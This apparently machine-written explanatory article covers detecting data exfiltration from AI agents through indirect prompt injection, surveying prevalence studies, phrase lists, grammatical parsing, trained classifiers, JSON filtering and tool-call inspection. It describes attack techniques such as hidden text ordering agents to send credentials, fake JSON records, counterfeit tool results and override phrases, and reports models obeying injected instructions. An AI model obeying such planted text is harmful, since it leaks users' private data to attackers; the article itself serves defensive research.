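# Imperative wording and JSON-shaped payloads as signals of data exfiltration in AI agents

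## What is inspected: retrieved text and agent outputs

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools as well as write text. A tool call is a structured request for an action, such as fetching a page or sending a message. It is usually written in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields and values. Much of what an agent reads comes from outside the conversation, including web pages, emails, documents, and the results of earlier tool calls. The model receives this retrieved content in the same stream of text as the user's request and cannot reliably tell the two apart.

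In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits that weakness by placing instructions in retrieved content for the agent to follow. Microsoft, in an account of its own defences, contrasts this with direct prompt injection, where the user is the attacker rather than the victim. Microsoft says one of the most widely reported impacts of indirect injection is exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone not entitled to it.

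One kind of defence looks for surface signs of data exfiltration: orders addressed to a model, text disguised as an official record, a secret in a field of an outgoing request, or an unfamiliar destination. Some of these signs appear in what the agent reads and others in what it produces, so a detector needs access to both.

### One case from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives an agent an access token for the company's code repository, and the token stays in the model's context. Later in the session, the developer asks the agent to summarise the release notes of a software library. The agent fetches the page, which has a paragraph below the notes in white text on a white background. This paragraph instructs AI assistants to send a usage report to a certain web address and to include any credentials they hold.

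The first inspection point comes after the page arrives and before the model processes it. A detector at this point can check the whole page, including the part that human visitors would not notice. It can flag the paragraph for its imperative wording or its hidden text, but it cannot determine whether the model will follow the instruction. It also cannot easily distinguish a live instruction from one quoted in a security tutorial. It misses material that reaches the model by another route, such as an image or a later tool result, unless it also checks that route.

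Suppose the model reads the page and follows its instructions. It writes a decent summary and also proposes a tool call, with the attacker's address in one field and the token in another. The second inspection point is after the agent proposes the call but before it is executed, so no data has left yet. A detector at this point has the tool's name, the destination and the value of every field, and it can compare those values with the token. The call does not show why the agent proposed it. If the developer had asked the agent to log in to the repository, the call would also contain the token, and only the destination would differ. A plain comparison also fails if the agent has encoded the token or split it across several calls.

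Data can also leak without a tool call. Microsoft describes replies containing an image whose web address contains the private data, so the user's browser sends the data out when it loads the image. Links can do the same when the user clicks them. The second check therefore has to cover the agent's written reply as well. It can still miss a leak in which no field contains anything suspicious. Microsoft notes that an attacker who can observe whether the agent called a tool learns one bit of information.

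Zscaler, a security company, documented two live campaigns of this general type, one of which posed as software documentation to run a payment scam. The attackers first pushed their pages up the search rankings so that agents would find them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The damage such an attack can do depends on the agent's tools. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that researchers at Forcepoint, another security company, rate a browser assistant that can only summarise as low-risk and an agent that can send email or make payments as a high-impact target.

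A detector combines its signals into one risk score, which is higher when the text or action looks more dangerous. The gate is the rule that maps this score to a response: allow, redact, ask a person or block. In the developer's case, the page might get a medium score, because many harmless pages also address AI systems, while the tool call might get a high one. A sensible gate could then deliver the summary but hold the call until the developer has reviewed it.

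Three rates describe how well this inspection works. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. If a detector flags 180 of 200 attacks and 20 of 1,000 harmless pages, its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 2%. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. It depends on the agent as much as on the detector, because a model that doesn't follow injected instructions will have a low attack success rate even without a detector.

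### Two meanings of "JSON-shaped"

People use "JSON-shaped" for two things that call for different checks.

In retrieved content, a JSON-shaped payload is text that imitates a structured record. Palo Alto Networks found an example in a scam advertisement designed to win approval from an AI ad reviewer. Hidden text on the page used closing brackets to make the genuine data appear to end, then added invented fields that marked the advertisement as having passed validation. In the company's data, published in March 2026, tricks with JSON or similar syntax made up 7.0% of the persuasion methods, and social engineering (false authority, urgency, invented test scenarios) made up 85.2%.

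JSON formatting in an outgoing tool call is not evidence of exfiltration, because nearly every tool call uses it. The evidence is a private value in one of the fields, combined with an address that should not receive it. A detector can therefore treat layout as a weak warning sign in retrieved text, but it has to read the values in outgoing calls.

### How common injections are on the public web

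Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts for injections that people had actually planted. The pages came from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive. The team added 3,346 items by searching for injection phrases on Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-facing machines directly. Because those items were selected for containing such phrases, only the Common Crawl figures can be used to estimate prevalence.

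The team gathered known injection wordings from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations. They then varied the parts of each phrase ("commands" for "instructions", one verb for another) until they had 3,963 distinct indicators. An algorithm that looks for all the phrases in a single pass made the search practical. The team judged that machine-learning detectors would require too much computation at this scale.

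The search returned 31,206 matches, of which the team confirmed 15,387 as injections. Much of the rest was text about injections, such as tutorials, documentation, code samples and news. Two reviewers sorted the matches, largely in groups of similar cases, by whether the text instructed a model or only described or quoted an instruction. The exception was HTTP headers, which a server sends before the page itself, where they accepted every match as genuine. That assumption is reasonable because no standard header contains such phrases, but about half of the confirmed cases (7,887) depend on it.

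These figures also show that when attacks are rare, most flagged pages can be false positives even if the false positive rate is low. On Common Crawl, 20,350 pages matched, and 9,676 of them held a confirmed injection. The other 10,674 were wrongly flagged, or about nine per million pages searched. But only about eight pages per million held a confirmed injection, so more than half of the flagged pages were harmless. Google had the same problem in its own scan of Common Crawl, published in April 2026. Most of its first matches were educational material, and it had to pass them through its Gemini model and then human reviewers.

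Khodayari and colleagues sorted the confirmed injections by aim. One injection can have several aims, so the rows add up to more than 15,387.

| Aim | What the text typically asks of the model | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| System disruption | Return random or corrupted output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Data protection | Do not reuse or train on this content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| AI bot identification | Include a marker that exposes an automated reader | 3,096 | 245 |
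| Generic override | Drop earlier instructions, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Reputation manipulation | Praise, cite or recommend something | 1,521 | 139 |
| Data exfiltration | Reveal the system prompt or other secrets | 13 | 10 |

Most prompt injections found on web pages are not attempts to steal data. On Common Crawl, 80.6% came from the site's own operator, and many are from owners who object to having their pages scraped. Of the 13 exfiltration attempts in the collection, nine targeted the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and four targeted secrets such as API keys. Google also saw only a small number of data theft attempts and found them unsophisticated. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that Forcepoint found ten live payloads, with aims that included API key theft.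 These are far too few examples to estimate a detector's recall, so anyone testing for exfiltration has to construct most of the attacks.

About one in nine confirmed injections (1,716) sat inside a JSON object, usually the metadata that sites publish for search engines. Unlike the fake record in the scam advertisement, these records are genuine, but one of the values is an instruction to a model. A detector that looks only for fake structure would miss the injection.

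The totals are a lower bound, as Khodayari and colleagues stress. A phrase search misses instructions in other languages, disguised spellings, new wordings, text inside images and polite requests that contain none of the stock phrases. Palo Alto Networks found several of these on live pages, including look-alike letters from other alphabets and commands split across page elements. The search's recall is unknown because nobody has counted the injections it missed. The search method also affects the results. Many of the indicators were override phrases, so it was almost guaranteed that a very high share of the injections found would be attempts to override the model's current task. Khodayari and colleagues report a share of 99% and infer that defences should look for override patterns first.

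Common Crawl's coverage is also incomplete. It has little content from behind logins, and a site can serve an injection only to AI agents while showing the archive's crawler a clean page. The archive contains no private email, which Microsoft names as a route for injections. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examines one neglected source, hidden text in GitHub issues, pull requests, comments and project descriptions. Google repeated its scan on successive editions of the archive and found a 32% relative rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026.

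### Presence and success

To test how often models follow instructions injected into pages, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of their injections, each from a different page, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages in four formats. They checked all 5,200 runs by hand and found that the model followed the injected instruction in 81 of them (1.6%).

Models followed the hidden instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on HTML and 0.2% on the raw server response. The team thinks this is because converting a page to plain text removes the evidence that someone had hidden the instruction. Some of the gap arose because a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the raw ones failed when the input was too long for the model. For the first inspection point, the result suggests checking the page before any software converts it to plain text. The test involved only summaries, with no tool calls,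 so it is weak evidence of how often an agent would actually send out a token.

In six cases, a model recognised the injection and complied anyway. An injection can also be present without the attack succeeding, which matters when interpreting a detector's test results. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) count an injection as present if the input contains an injected instruction, and an attack as successful only if the response materially follows that instruction. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, separated successful attacks from failed ones, and measured how well five detection methods distinguished each group from 1,000 harmless inputs.

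AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so guessing gives 0.5. PIShield, a method trained to tell injected inputs from clean ones, reached an AUROC of 0.898 on the failed attacks against Qwen but only 0.637 on the successful ones. Against Gemma, it reached 0.980 on the failed attacks and 0.821 on the successful ones. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention has shifted from the user's instruction, did better on the successful attacks against Qwen, reaching 0.949 compared with 0.691 on the failed ones.

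A plausible reason is that blatant injections are easy for the detector to spot and for the model to refuse, while subtle ones get past both. The evidence is limited because all five methods read the model's internal state rather than the text alone, the two models are fairly small, and the researchers had strengthened some of the attacks so that they would succeed. Still, most text classifiers learn from the same kind of label as PIShield, injected or clean, and there is no obvious reason they would avoid this weakness.

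Suppose 1,000 injections reach an agent and 50 of them would make it leak the token. A detector that flags 900 crude injections but none of those 50 has 90% recall, yet it prevents no leaks. Gupta and Tembey therefore want evaluations to report detection of successful attacks separately.

That requires deciding what counts as a successful attack. In the developer's case, the agent might mention the hidden paragraph in its summary, propose the call, or send the token. Microsoft calls an injection successful once the model follows the attacker's instructions, but calls it a vulnerability only if it has a security impact. For exfiltration, the stricter test is whether private data reached the attacker. By that test, the attack fails if the gate stops the agent's call, even if the page completely fooled the agent.

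## Flagging instructions in retrieved text by their wording

When a user asks an agent to summarise a page, the page's author has no authority to give the agent new tasks, so a sentence ordering an AI assistant to send, open or delete something is out of place there. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection*, argue that indirect injection succeeds because the outside text contains an instruction that changes the model's behaviour. If so, a detector can look for the instruction itself without knowing what the attacker wants or which secret is at risk.

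Flagging instructions by their wording can raise false alarms, because harmless documents often contain instructions to human readers. It can also miss attacks, because an attacker can ask for something without phrasing it as a command. Developers can detect instructions by matching phrases, parsing grammar or training a classifier, and these methods vary in how well they handle each problem.

### Phrase lists and regular expressions

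The simplest detector is a list of phrases that attackers often use, such as those telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions. A regular expression can match many variants of a phrase with one pattern. For example, a pattern might match a verb meaning "disregard", followed by up to three other words and then a noun such as "instructions" or "rules". With five verbs and four nouns, it covers 20 pairs. Khodayari and colleagues instead listed each variant as a separate phrase.

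*InjecGuard* (2024), a paper about false alarms in injection detectors, uses a procedure that would also work for choosing the words on the list. The procedure compares how often each word occurs in a collection of known injections and in a collection of ordinary user inputs. Words that are much more frequent in the injections become candidates, and a second step removes candidates that have no real connection with injection. For example, if "ignore" occurs in 300 of 1,000 injections and 5 of 1,000 ordinary inputs, it is 60 times as common in the injections and belongs on the list. If "your" occurs in 600 and 400, the ratio is only 1.5 and the word is of little use.

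Phrase matching takes so little compute that it can run on every page, and a developer can see which phrase caused an alarm. But like Khodayari and colleagues' search, it misses new wordings and matches text that only quotes an injection. A match is therefore a reason to look more closely at a page, and how much it should add to a risk score depends on the other signals.

### Grammatical parsing

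A program can use a dependency parser to recognise a command by its structure, whatever words it contains. The parser links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, except for the root, which is usually the main verb. In "The server stores the file", the root is "stores" and its subject is "server". In "Store the file", the root has no subject, as is usual for commands in English.

Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, published seven rules for finding imperatives with spaCy, an open-source language-processing library. The rules pick out:

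- a root verb without a subject, as in "Leave the UK";
- any verb coordinated with such a verb, usually by "and";
- "let's" or "let us" followed by a verb;
- a verb preceded by "please";
- a sentence that opens with "do not";
- a verb that has a subject but no modal verb such as "should" or "must", as in "You stop that";
- certain other verb forms, to cover unusual constructions such as "Help needed urgently".

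The detector labels a text as an injection if it finds more than one imperative.

The detector flags the harmless request "Please summarise this page and give the name of the reader's project" because it contains two imperatives. The root verb, "summarise", counts as an imperative because it has no subject and follows "please". "Give" also counts because it is coordinated with "summarise".

The other version is "A complete summary of this page would also give the name of the reader's project." The root is "give", its subject is "summary", and "would" is a modal verb. None of the rules applies, so the text passes. A model might still include the name to make its summary complete.

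The threshold of two also lets through an injection that contains a single command. Political opinions require some tolerance of single commands, because "Leave the UK" is a legitimate opinion. But the paper's own example of coordinated verbs, a call to stop illegal immigration and start protecting citizens, contains two imperatives and could easily be genuine. The rule about subjects without modal verbs, read literally, would match a plain statement such as "You own the copyright", so anyone who reuses it would need to narrow it.

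The team wrote these rules for an experiment in digital democracy, in which a language model reads a small group's opinions on a policy question and drafts a consensus statement. The opinions came from a 2023 British study. The team replaced one opinion in each group with an injection meant to influence the statement. They wrote 40 injection templates, eight for each of five strategies: direct orders, emotional appeals, false authority, invented statistics, and claims that agreement was impossible.

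They then compared the parser with two language-model detectors on 753 genuine opinions and 10,926 injected texts. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, an open model that classifies text according to a written policy, performed best, flagging 99.31% of the injected texts and none of the genuine opinions. Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which includes a later version of the study, reports that SafeGuard exceeded 99% on every strategy and substantially outperformed both the parser and the other model, Qwen3Guard.

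SafeGuard had an advantage over the parser because its policy was to flag opinions written to influence the AI and to accept other imperative language. It could therefore take into account whom a command addressed, while the parser could only count commands. The task was also fairly easy, because someone writing about the minimum wage has no reason to mention an AI assistant, whereas the author of a technical page may have several. All the injected texts came from the 40 templates, which limited their variety. Zero false positives in 753 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.4%.

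The thesis gives a reason to look for commands. Direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible shifted the consensus more often than the other three strategies across a range of fairly small models. It also shows that good detection may not be enough to fix the output. When the team replaced every flagged opinion with a deletion notice, the share of consensus statements whose stance changed fell only from 57.9% to 47.7%. The model was bad at counting opinions, which caused much of the remaining problem. After the team also summarised each opinion in a fixed structure and trained the model to tally them, the share fell to 20.2%.

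### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns to distinguish injected text from clean text using labelled examples. Real injections are scarce, so researchers usually make their own by inserting instructions into clean documents.

In *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) took about 38,000 documents from SQuAD and TriviaQA, two collections of questions with accompanying passages. They paired each document with an instruction from Stanford Alpaca, a public set of instructions for training chat models. They left 40% of the documents clean and inserted the instruction into the rest, at the beginning (15% of all documents), in the middle (30%) or at the end (15%). Varying the position prevents the classifier from learning that injections always come last.

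Their classifiers take only the document as input. Some produce one score for "injected" and one for "clean", and the higher score determines the label. Others are generative models, and the team compares their scores for the words "yes" and "no". The team tested both kinds on injected instructions with phishing, advertising or propaganda aims. The specially trained models did well, while general chat models and existing open-source detectors did poorly. The training examples contained bare instructions without any phrase telling the model to ignore its task, but the test included attacks with such phrases and with fake completed answers. This suggests that the classifiers had learned more than a list of stock phrases.

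The team also removed injections by splitting a document into sentences and discarding those the classifier flagged. This worked better overall than training a separate model to extract the injected passage, but extraction worked better at the end of a document, where injections were most effective.

Wen and colleagues built their data in a similar way, from Wikipedia and news articles, but their detector uses measurements from inside a language model instead of working directly from the words. It feeds the document to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and takes two measurements from the model's middle layers. One is the hidden state at the last token (a word or part of a word), which is the set of numbers the model has computed by that point. The other is the gradient for the reply "Sure", which measures how the model's internal weights would have to change to make that reply more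 likely. The idea is that "Sure" is a natural reply to an instruction but an odd one to an encyclopaedia article. A small neural network then combines the two measurements to decide whether the document contains an instruction. It needed only 200 training documents, half of them with an inserted instruction.

On new documents built from the same sources as the training data, the detector was right 99.60% of the time. Its accuracy was 96.90% on a harder test, which inserted instructions from BIPIA, an injection benchmark, into news articles, neither of which it had seen in training. A language model fine-tuned to do the same job fell further, from 99.05% to 91.70%. Simply asking the model whether a text contained a hidden instruction gave 56.35% and 44.65%, about what guessing would achieve on an evenly divided test. Removing the gradients lowered the detector's accuracy only slightly, to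 99.30% on familiar material and 96.20% on the harder test, so a developer might reasonably leave them out to save computation.

Wen and colleagues also found that, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the target, the attack success rate on BIPIA fell from 33.57% to 0.12%. That is a large drop, but the attack success rate does not count the clean documents that the detector would have discarded. An accuracy of 96.90% on 2,000 documents means 62 errors, without showing how many were missed injections and how many were false alarms.

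That difference matters where injections are rare. At the injection rate Khodayari and colleagues found on Common Crawl, a detector that caught every injection and wrongly flagged 1% of clean pages would raise about 1,250 false alarms for each real injection.

The training data also makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Encyclopaedia and news articles mostly describe things, so almost any instruction in them stands out. The inserted instruction is usually unrelated to the surrounding text, so a classifier may be detecting the change of subject. Chen and colleagues found some evidence that these detectors depend on their training material. Their classifiers rarely flagged clean documents like those they were trained on, but did flag clean documents from other sources. These errors were less common with stronger models and with more fluent documents.

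### Google's Retrieved Data Classifier

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes a detector tested by Google DeepMind, the Retrieved Data Classifier, which required no special training. It gives a second language model the agent's full prompt, including any retrieved email, along with a question about whether the prompt contains an injection. The classifier flags the email as an attack if the model is more likely to answer "yes" than "no". The second model can run at the same time as the agent, so the check need not add much delay.

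The test attacks arrived by email and tried to make the agent send out the user's passport number. Google generated them with three automated search methods. Beam Search adds strings of random-looking characters, while Actor Critic and TAP write in natural language. To measure the false positive rate, Google combined each of 1,000 spam emails that contained no injection with ten different user requests.

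| What the classifier flagged | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic attacks | 63.6% | 97.6% |
| Actor Critic attacks that would have succeeded | 59.8% | 99.7% |
| Beam Search attacks | 71.1% | 95.7% |
| Beam Search attacks that would have succeeded | 70% | 96.4% |
| TAP attacks | 89% | 96.4% |
| TAP attacks that would have succeeded | 70% | 100% |
| Harmless spam emails | 82.1% | 31.1% |

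In the Flash tests, the classifier flagged harmless spam more often than it flagged Actor Critic or Beam Search attacks, so against either method an alarm was weak evidence that the email was harmless. The Pro results were much better, but the classifier still flagged nearly a third of the harmless emails. Google's explanation is that the second model had been fine-tuned to detect unsafe content, which spam resembles. If that is right, ordinary work emails would cause fewer false alarms, but the test did not include any. Google also suggests that the classifier might do better if it read only the retrieved email instead of the whole prompt.

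For Flash, the classifier caught 89% of all TAP attacks but only 70% of those that would have worked, which is the problem Gupta and Tembey later described.

Google also tried a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable text is under a language model. When set to flag 1% of harmless emails, it caught about 70% of the Beam Search attacks and none of the natural-language ones. Perplexity filtering is therefore useful only against attacks that produce unusual text.

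The Retrieved Data Classifier may also be unable to separate instructions from data, just like the agent it protects, because it is a language model reading text that an attacker wrote. An attacker could add a sentence aimed at the classifier, such as a claim that the email has already passed a security review. The fake record that Palo Alto Networks found was an attempt of this kind, aimed at an AI ad reviewer. The possible damage is smaller than with the agent, because a deceived classifier lets the injection reach the agent but has no tools to send data itself and answers only "yes" or "no". Google's scores do not measure this risk, since the search methods optimised the attacks against the agent, not the classifier.

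All these results are from 2025 and come from even older models. Shi and colleagues warn that their findings on Gemini 1.5 often differed from those on Gemini 2.0, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. Newer detectors include SafeGuard, from October 2025, and LLaDA-Guard, a safety classifier presented in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) and built on a model that learns by filling in masked words. The most relevant later evidence on detectors that read a model's internal state, such as Wen and colleagues', is Gupta and Tembey's 2026 test, in which PIShield did worse on the attacks that succeeded.

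### Harmless text full of commands

A recipe that tells the cook to preheat the oven and grease the tin contains two imperatives, so the parsing rules would label it an injection. Software manuals consist largely of numbered commands. A support email may say "Please restart the router and reply with the error code", which combines "please", two imperatives and a request to send information. In code documentation, programmers often describe a function with a bare verb, as in "Return the list of users", and warnings often start with "Do not".

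Documentation can resemble an exfiltration attempt in its content as well. A web service's guide normally tells developers to put their access key in a field and send it to a given address, so a legitimate instruction can combine a command, a secret and a destination.

A command's intended reader is a better clue than its grammar. The commands in a recipe are meant for a cook, while those in the hidden paragraph of the developer's release notes are meant for an AI assistant. A detector can look for words that refer to a model, its user or its current task, and for actions that the agent's tools could carry out. This helps with recipes but less with technical material, because tutorials on AI systems often mention models and many site owners tell AI systems not to scrape their sites. Some software projects also publish instructions that the developer wants coding agents to follow.

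In such cases, whether to flag an instruction depends on what the user asked for. If the user told the agent to install a library by following its guide, the guide's command to download a file is part of the job. If the user asked only for a summary, the agent has no reason to follow that command. A detector needs the user's request as well as the page to tell these cases apart, but Chen and colleagues' and Wen and colleagues' detectors take only the page as input.

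*NotInject*, the test set that *InjecGuard* introduced, measures one part of the problem. It checks whether a detector reacts to suspicious words in innocent sentences. The researchers took the trigger words they had found by comparing frequencies and had language models write harmless everyday sentences around them. The set contains 113 sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. Any alarm is a false positive. *Safety Reconstructed* reports results for several current safety classifiers:

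| Classifier | One trigger word | Two trigger words | Three trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% |
| Llama-Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |

Granite, the most affected classifier, wrongly flagged 1.77% of harmless sentences with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. This suggests that some classifiers partly add up suspicious words, much as a phrase list would. Raising the alarm threshold may not solve this, because Qwen3Guard's average confidence was about 78% when it wrongly flagged sentences with three trigger words.

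The counts are small, however. Each sentence accounts for 0.88 percentage points, so Granite's 10.62% is 12 sentences and Qwen3Guard's 3.54% is four. A perfect score also proves little, because a classifier that never flagged anything would get one too. Most of these classifiers are general safety filters that look for many kinds of harmful content, so some may score well on *NotInject* because they are not very sensitive to injections. The false positive rate is informative only alongside recall on real or realistic attacks.

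*NotInject* also tests vocabulary rather than grammar. Its sentences contain words that are common in injections, but a recipe has few of those words and many commands. A detector could score perfectly on *NotInject* and still flag every installation guide. Developers therefore need clean test documents of the kinds their agent will actually read, with a separate false positive rate for each kind. If a detector flags 40% of manuals and nothing else, and manuals are 5% of the test set, its overall false positive rate is only 2%, but an agent that reads only manuals would raise a false alarm on 40% of its documents.

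### How often people phrase requests as commands

The wording signal also assumes that someone who wants a model to do something will use a command. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) provides some evidence on how people talk to models, based on 2,000 English prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, half from 2023 and half from 2025. Two language models helped label the prompts, and the researchers checked and corrected every label.

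Nearly all the prompts contained a request. The table gives each form as a share of those requests. A few prompts contained both a question and a command, so they count twice.

| Form of the request | Example | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | "Translate the song." | 34.1% | 28.0% |
| Question seeking information | "Who wrote this song?" | 32.3% | 31.4% |
| Statement | "I need this song translated." | 17.6% | 19.8% |
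| Request in the form of a question | "Can you translate this song?" | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Fragment | "To English" | 4.3% | 9.0% |
| Material with no instruction | Pasted lyrics | 3.9% | 7.6% |

Commands were a minority in both years, and their share fell by six percentage points. Polite markers such as "please" also fell, from 16.2% of requests to 10.9%, which makes the parser's "please" rule less useful. The biggest change was among prompts that asked for a task, where the share that did not name the action rose from 37.1% to 52.0%. Part of that rise came from follow-up messages in longer conversations, but opening messages showed a similar trend.

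A detector that flagged only commands would have missed about 72% of the requests in the 2025 sample, even if it caught every command. Users evidently expect models to act on statements and fragments too, and an attacker can exploit that ability. For example, a sentence saying that complete reports always include a certain detail may lead a model to include it, just as an order would.

The study does not show that attackers are giving up commands, though. A user can write "To English" because the text to translate is already in the conversation, but an attacker who plants an instruction in a web page usually knows little about the conversation it will enter. To steal an access token, the attacker has to specify what to send and where to send it, and so can rely less on fragments and hints. Attackers may write more like technical users, and Šekrst and Karlić found signs that those users' prompts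 are instead becoming longer and more explicit.

The sample contains only English conversations that people chose to make public. The mix of ChatGPT users changed between the two years, so the figures do not show that individuals changed their habits. The parsing rules are also limited to English, since many languages mark commands with verb endings or leave out the subject in ordinary statements. In Spanish or Italian, a rule that treats a missing subject as the sign of a command would flag many plain descriptions.

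A command addressed to a model is worth noticing, but the absence of one is weak evidence that a page is harmless. Classifiers may do better than parsers if their training data includes requests that aren't phrased as commands. If nearly all the inserted instructions are commands, a classifier can score very well on its own test set and still miss a polite suggestion. Its developers would find this out only by testing it on attacks reworded to avoid commands.

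## Finding structured payloads and secrets in text and tool calls

An attacker who avoids commands can still make a request seem authoritative by formatting it like a system message or tool output. A detector can look for this imitation in retrieved text, but in the agent's own tool calls it has to examine the values.

### Imitation of trusted formats

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) presents PIAtlas, a taxonomy that sorts injections by how attackers construct them, not by where they plant them or what they want. One of its six classes, structural spoofing, has five techniques in which injected text imitates the trusted format of a conversation so that it seems to come from a source with more authority. The taxonomy does not cover detection, so the last column adds a check that follows from each definition.

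| Technique | What the text imitates | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiters | Role labels, or the dividers between parts of a prompt | Look for lines that attribute the next passage to the system or the user |
| Control tokens | The special markers that separate messages in a model's chat format | Search for the exact markers of common models |
| Structured-data disguise | Settings, metadata or records that the model should trust | Look for sentences in fields that normally hold short values |
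| Fabricated dialogue | Earlier turns of a conversation | Compare with the real conversation |
| Counterfeit tool results | A tool's output or error message | Compare with the log of tool calls |

The software that runs the agent keeps a record of every message and tool call, so a detector can check for fabricated dialogue and fake tool results against that record instead of relying on wording. If a web page contains an error message from an email tool that the agent never used, the message is fake. The detector still has to recognise that the passage is meant to look like a tool result, which is harder if the attacker has only loosely copied the format.

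A data field can also present a demand as a requirement. For example, a product record might have a "completeness rules" field whose value states that a summary is valid only if it names the reader's current project. That sentence contains no command, so the parsing rules in the previous section would not flag it. A detector could instead look for a field name that suggests an obligation, such as "policy" or "validation", together with a full sentence about what a reply must contain. The name alone is weak evidence because ordinary data uses such names too. JSON Schema, a widely used standard for describing records, has a field named "required" whose value is a list of field names.

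According to Damianakis and Psounis, a disclosed attack that exfiltrated data through Slack's AI assistant combined an instruction phrased as a statement with a fake error message. A detector that relied on imperatives could have missed the statement but might have caught the fake error.

Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to label 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks and found structural spoofing in 35% of them. They found it in 76% of 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people wrote emails to trick a simulated assistant protected by working defences. They conclude that attackers who face a defence rely much more on faking the source of their text, so testing a detector only on the benchmarks would include too few of these attacks.

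The competition figure includes failed attacks, and only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and a second competition achieved their aim. Five of 13 real incidents disclosed between 2024 and 2026 involved structural spoofing, so a detector that looked only for that would have missed the other eight. The same false claim of authority written in ordinary prose is classed as social engineering and has no structural markers to detect.

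### Filtering JSON field by field

When a detector finds an injection in a tool result, it can discard the whole result, but the agent may need the rest. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to copy retrieved data while leaving out injected instructions. The filter also reads the user's request, which helps it keep harmless commands that belong to the task, such as the items on a to-do list.

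The team built its training examples from about 19,000 items in Stanford Alpaca that contain both an instruction and some data. They trained the filter on a clean copy of each item and three copies with different injections: a bare instruction, an order to ignore the earlier task, and a fake completed answer followed by a new instruction. The correct output was always the data without the injection. The team also cut some of the data short, because early versions tended to delete the injection and then invent a continuation.

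Tool results often arrive as JSON, and Wang and colleagues found that filtering the whole string can produce invalid JSON. The filter rewrites its input one token at a time, so when it deletes an instruction at the end of a text value, it may also delete the closing quotation mark that JSON requires. Suppose a calendar tool returns a title, a location and some notes, and the notes end with an injected instruction. If the filter drops the quotation mark after the notes, a program can no longer parse the record, and the agent may lose the title and location too.

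DataFilter avoids this by using ordinary code to handle the structure. A program parses the JSON, and the model filters each key and value separately, including those in nested objects. Keys need filtering because an attacker who controls the record can write an instruction in them. The program then rebuilds the record, adding the quotation marks and braces itself. In the calendar example, the filter could empty the notes without losing the title or location. Wang and colleagues say the same approach would work for HTML, XML and YAML, which a program can also take apart and reassemble.

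Parsing partly protects against the closing-bracket trick that Palo Alto Networks found. If the tool encoded its data correctly, any brackets inside a value are ordinary characters and stay inside that value when the program rebuilds the record. But the agent's model reads the record as a stream of text, so any brackets the filter left in could still mislead it.

Filtering each key and text value separately has drawbacks. A record with 50 keys and 50 text values needs 100 filtering steps, and an instruction spread over several fields may look harmless in each one. If the filter changes a key, any code that expects the original name will fail.

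Wang and colleagues tested DataFilter with a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks on agents with several tools. The attack success rate fell from 42.2% to 0.2% for injections presented as important instructions, and from 42.5% to 0.0% for injections that also used details such as the user's identity. Performance fell by about 1% across the benchmarks that measured usefulness. These results include the field-by-field method, but the team did not measure how much it contributed. The team also assumed that every injection contains an imperative sentence, so the results may not carry over to a requirement phrased as a statement.

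### Reading the values in a tool call

Harmless tool calls are also JSON, so only their values and destinations can distinguish them from malicious ones. The table shows a mock call made after the developer asked the agent to open a ticket about updating a library. The agent attaches an empty log file and its checksum, a short string computed from a file's contents that lets the recipient confirm the file arrived intact.

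| Field | Value | What a detector can infer |
|---|---|---|
| `tool` | `create_ticket` | The call sends text to another system, so every field needs checking |
| `destination` | The company's ticket system | The developer asked the agent to use it |
| `title` | Update the library to version 4.2 | The text comes from the request and contains nothing private |
| `checksum` | `da39a3ee5e6b4b0d3255bfef95601890afd80709` | It looks random, but it is the standard SHA-1 checksum of an empty file |
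| `token_limit` | 2000 | The name contains "token", but the value is a small number |
| `contact` | The developer's work email address | It is personal information, but the ticket system needs it |

Simple checks would flag this harmless call. A search for suspicious field names would match `token_limit`, and a search for random-looking strings would match `checksum`.

If the destination were a website the developer had never mentioned, the title, checksum and token limit would still be harmless, but a stranger would receive the developer's email address. The warning sign is a private value going to an unfamiliar destination. Neither is a reliable sign alone, because agents often send passwords to log in and often contact unfamiliar sites.

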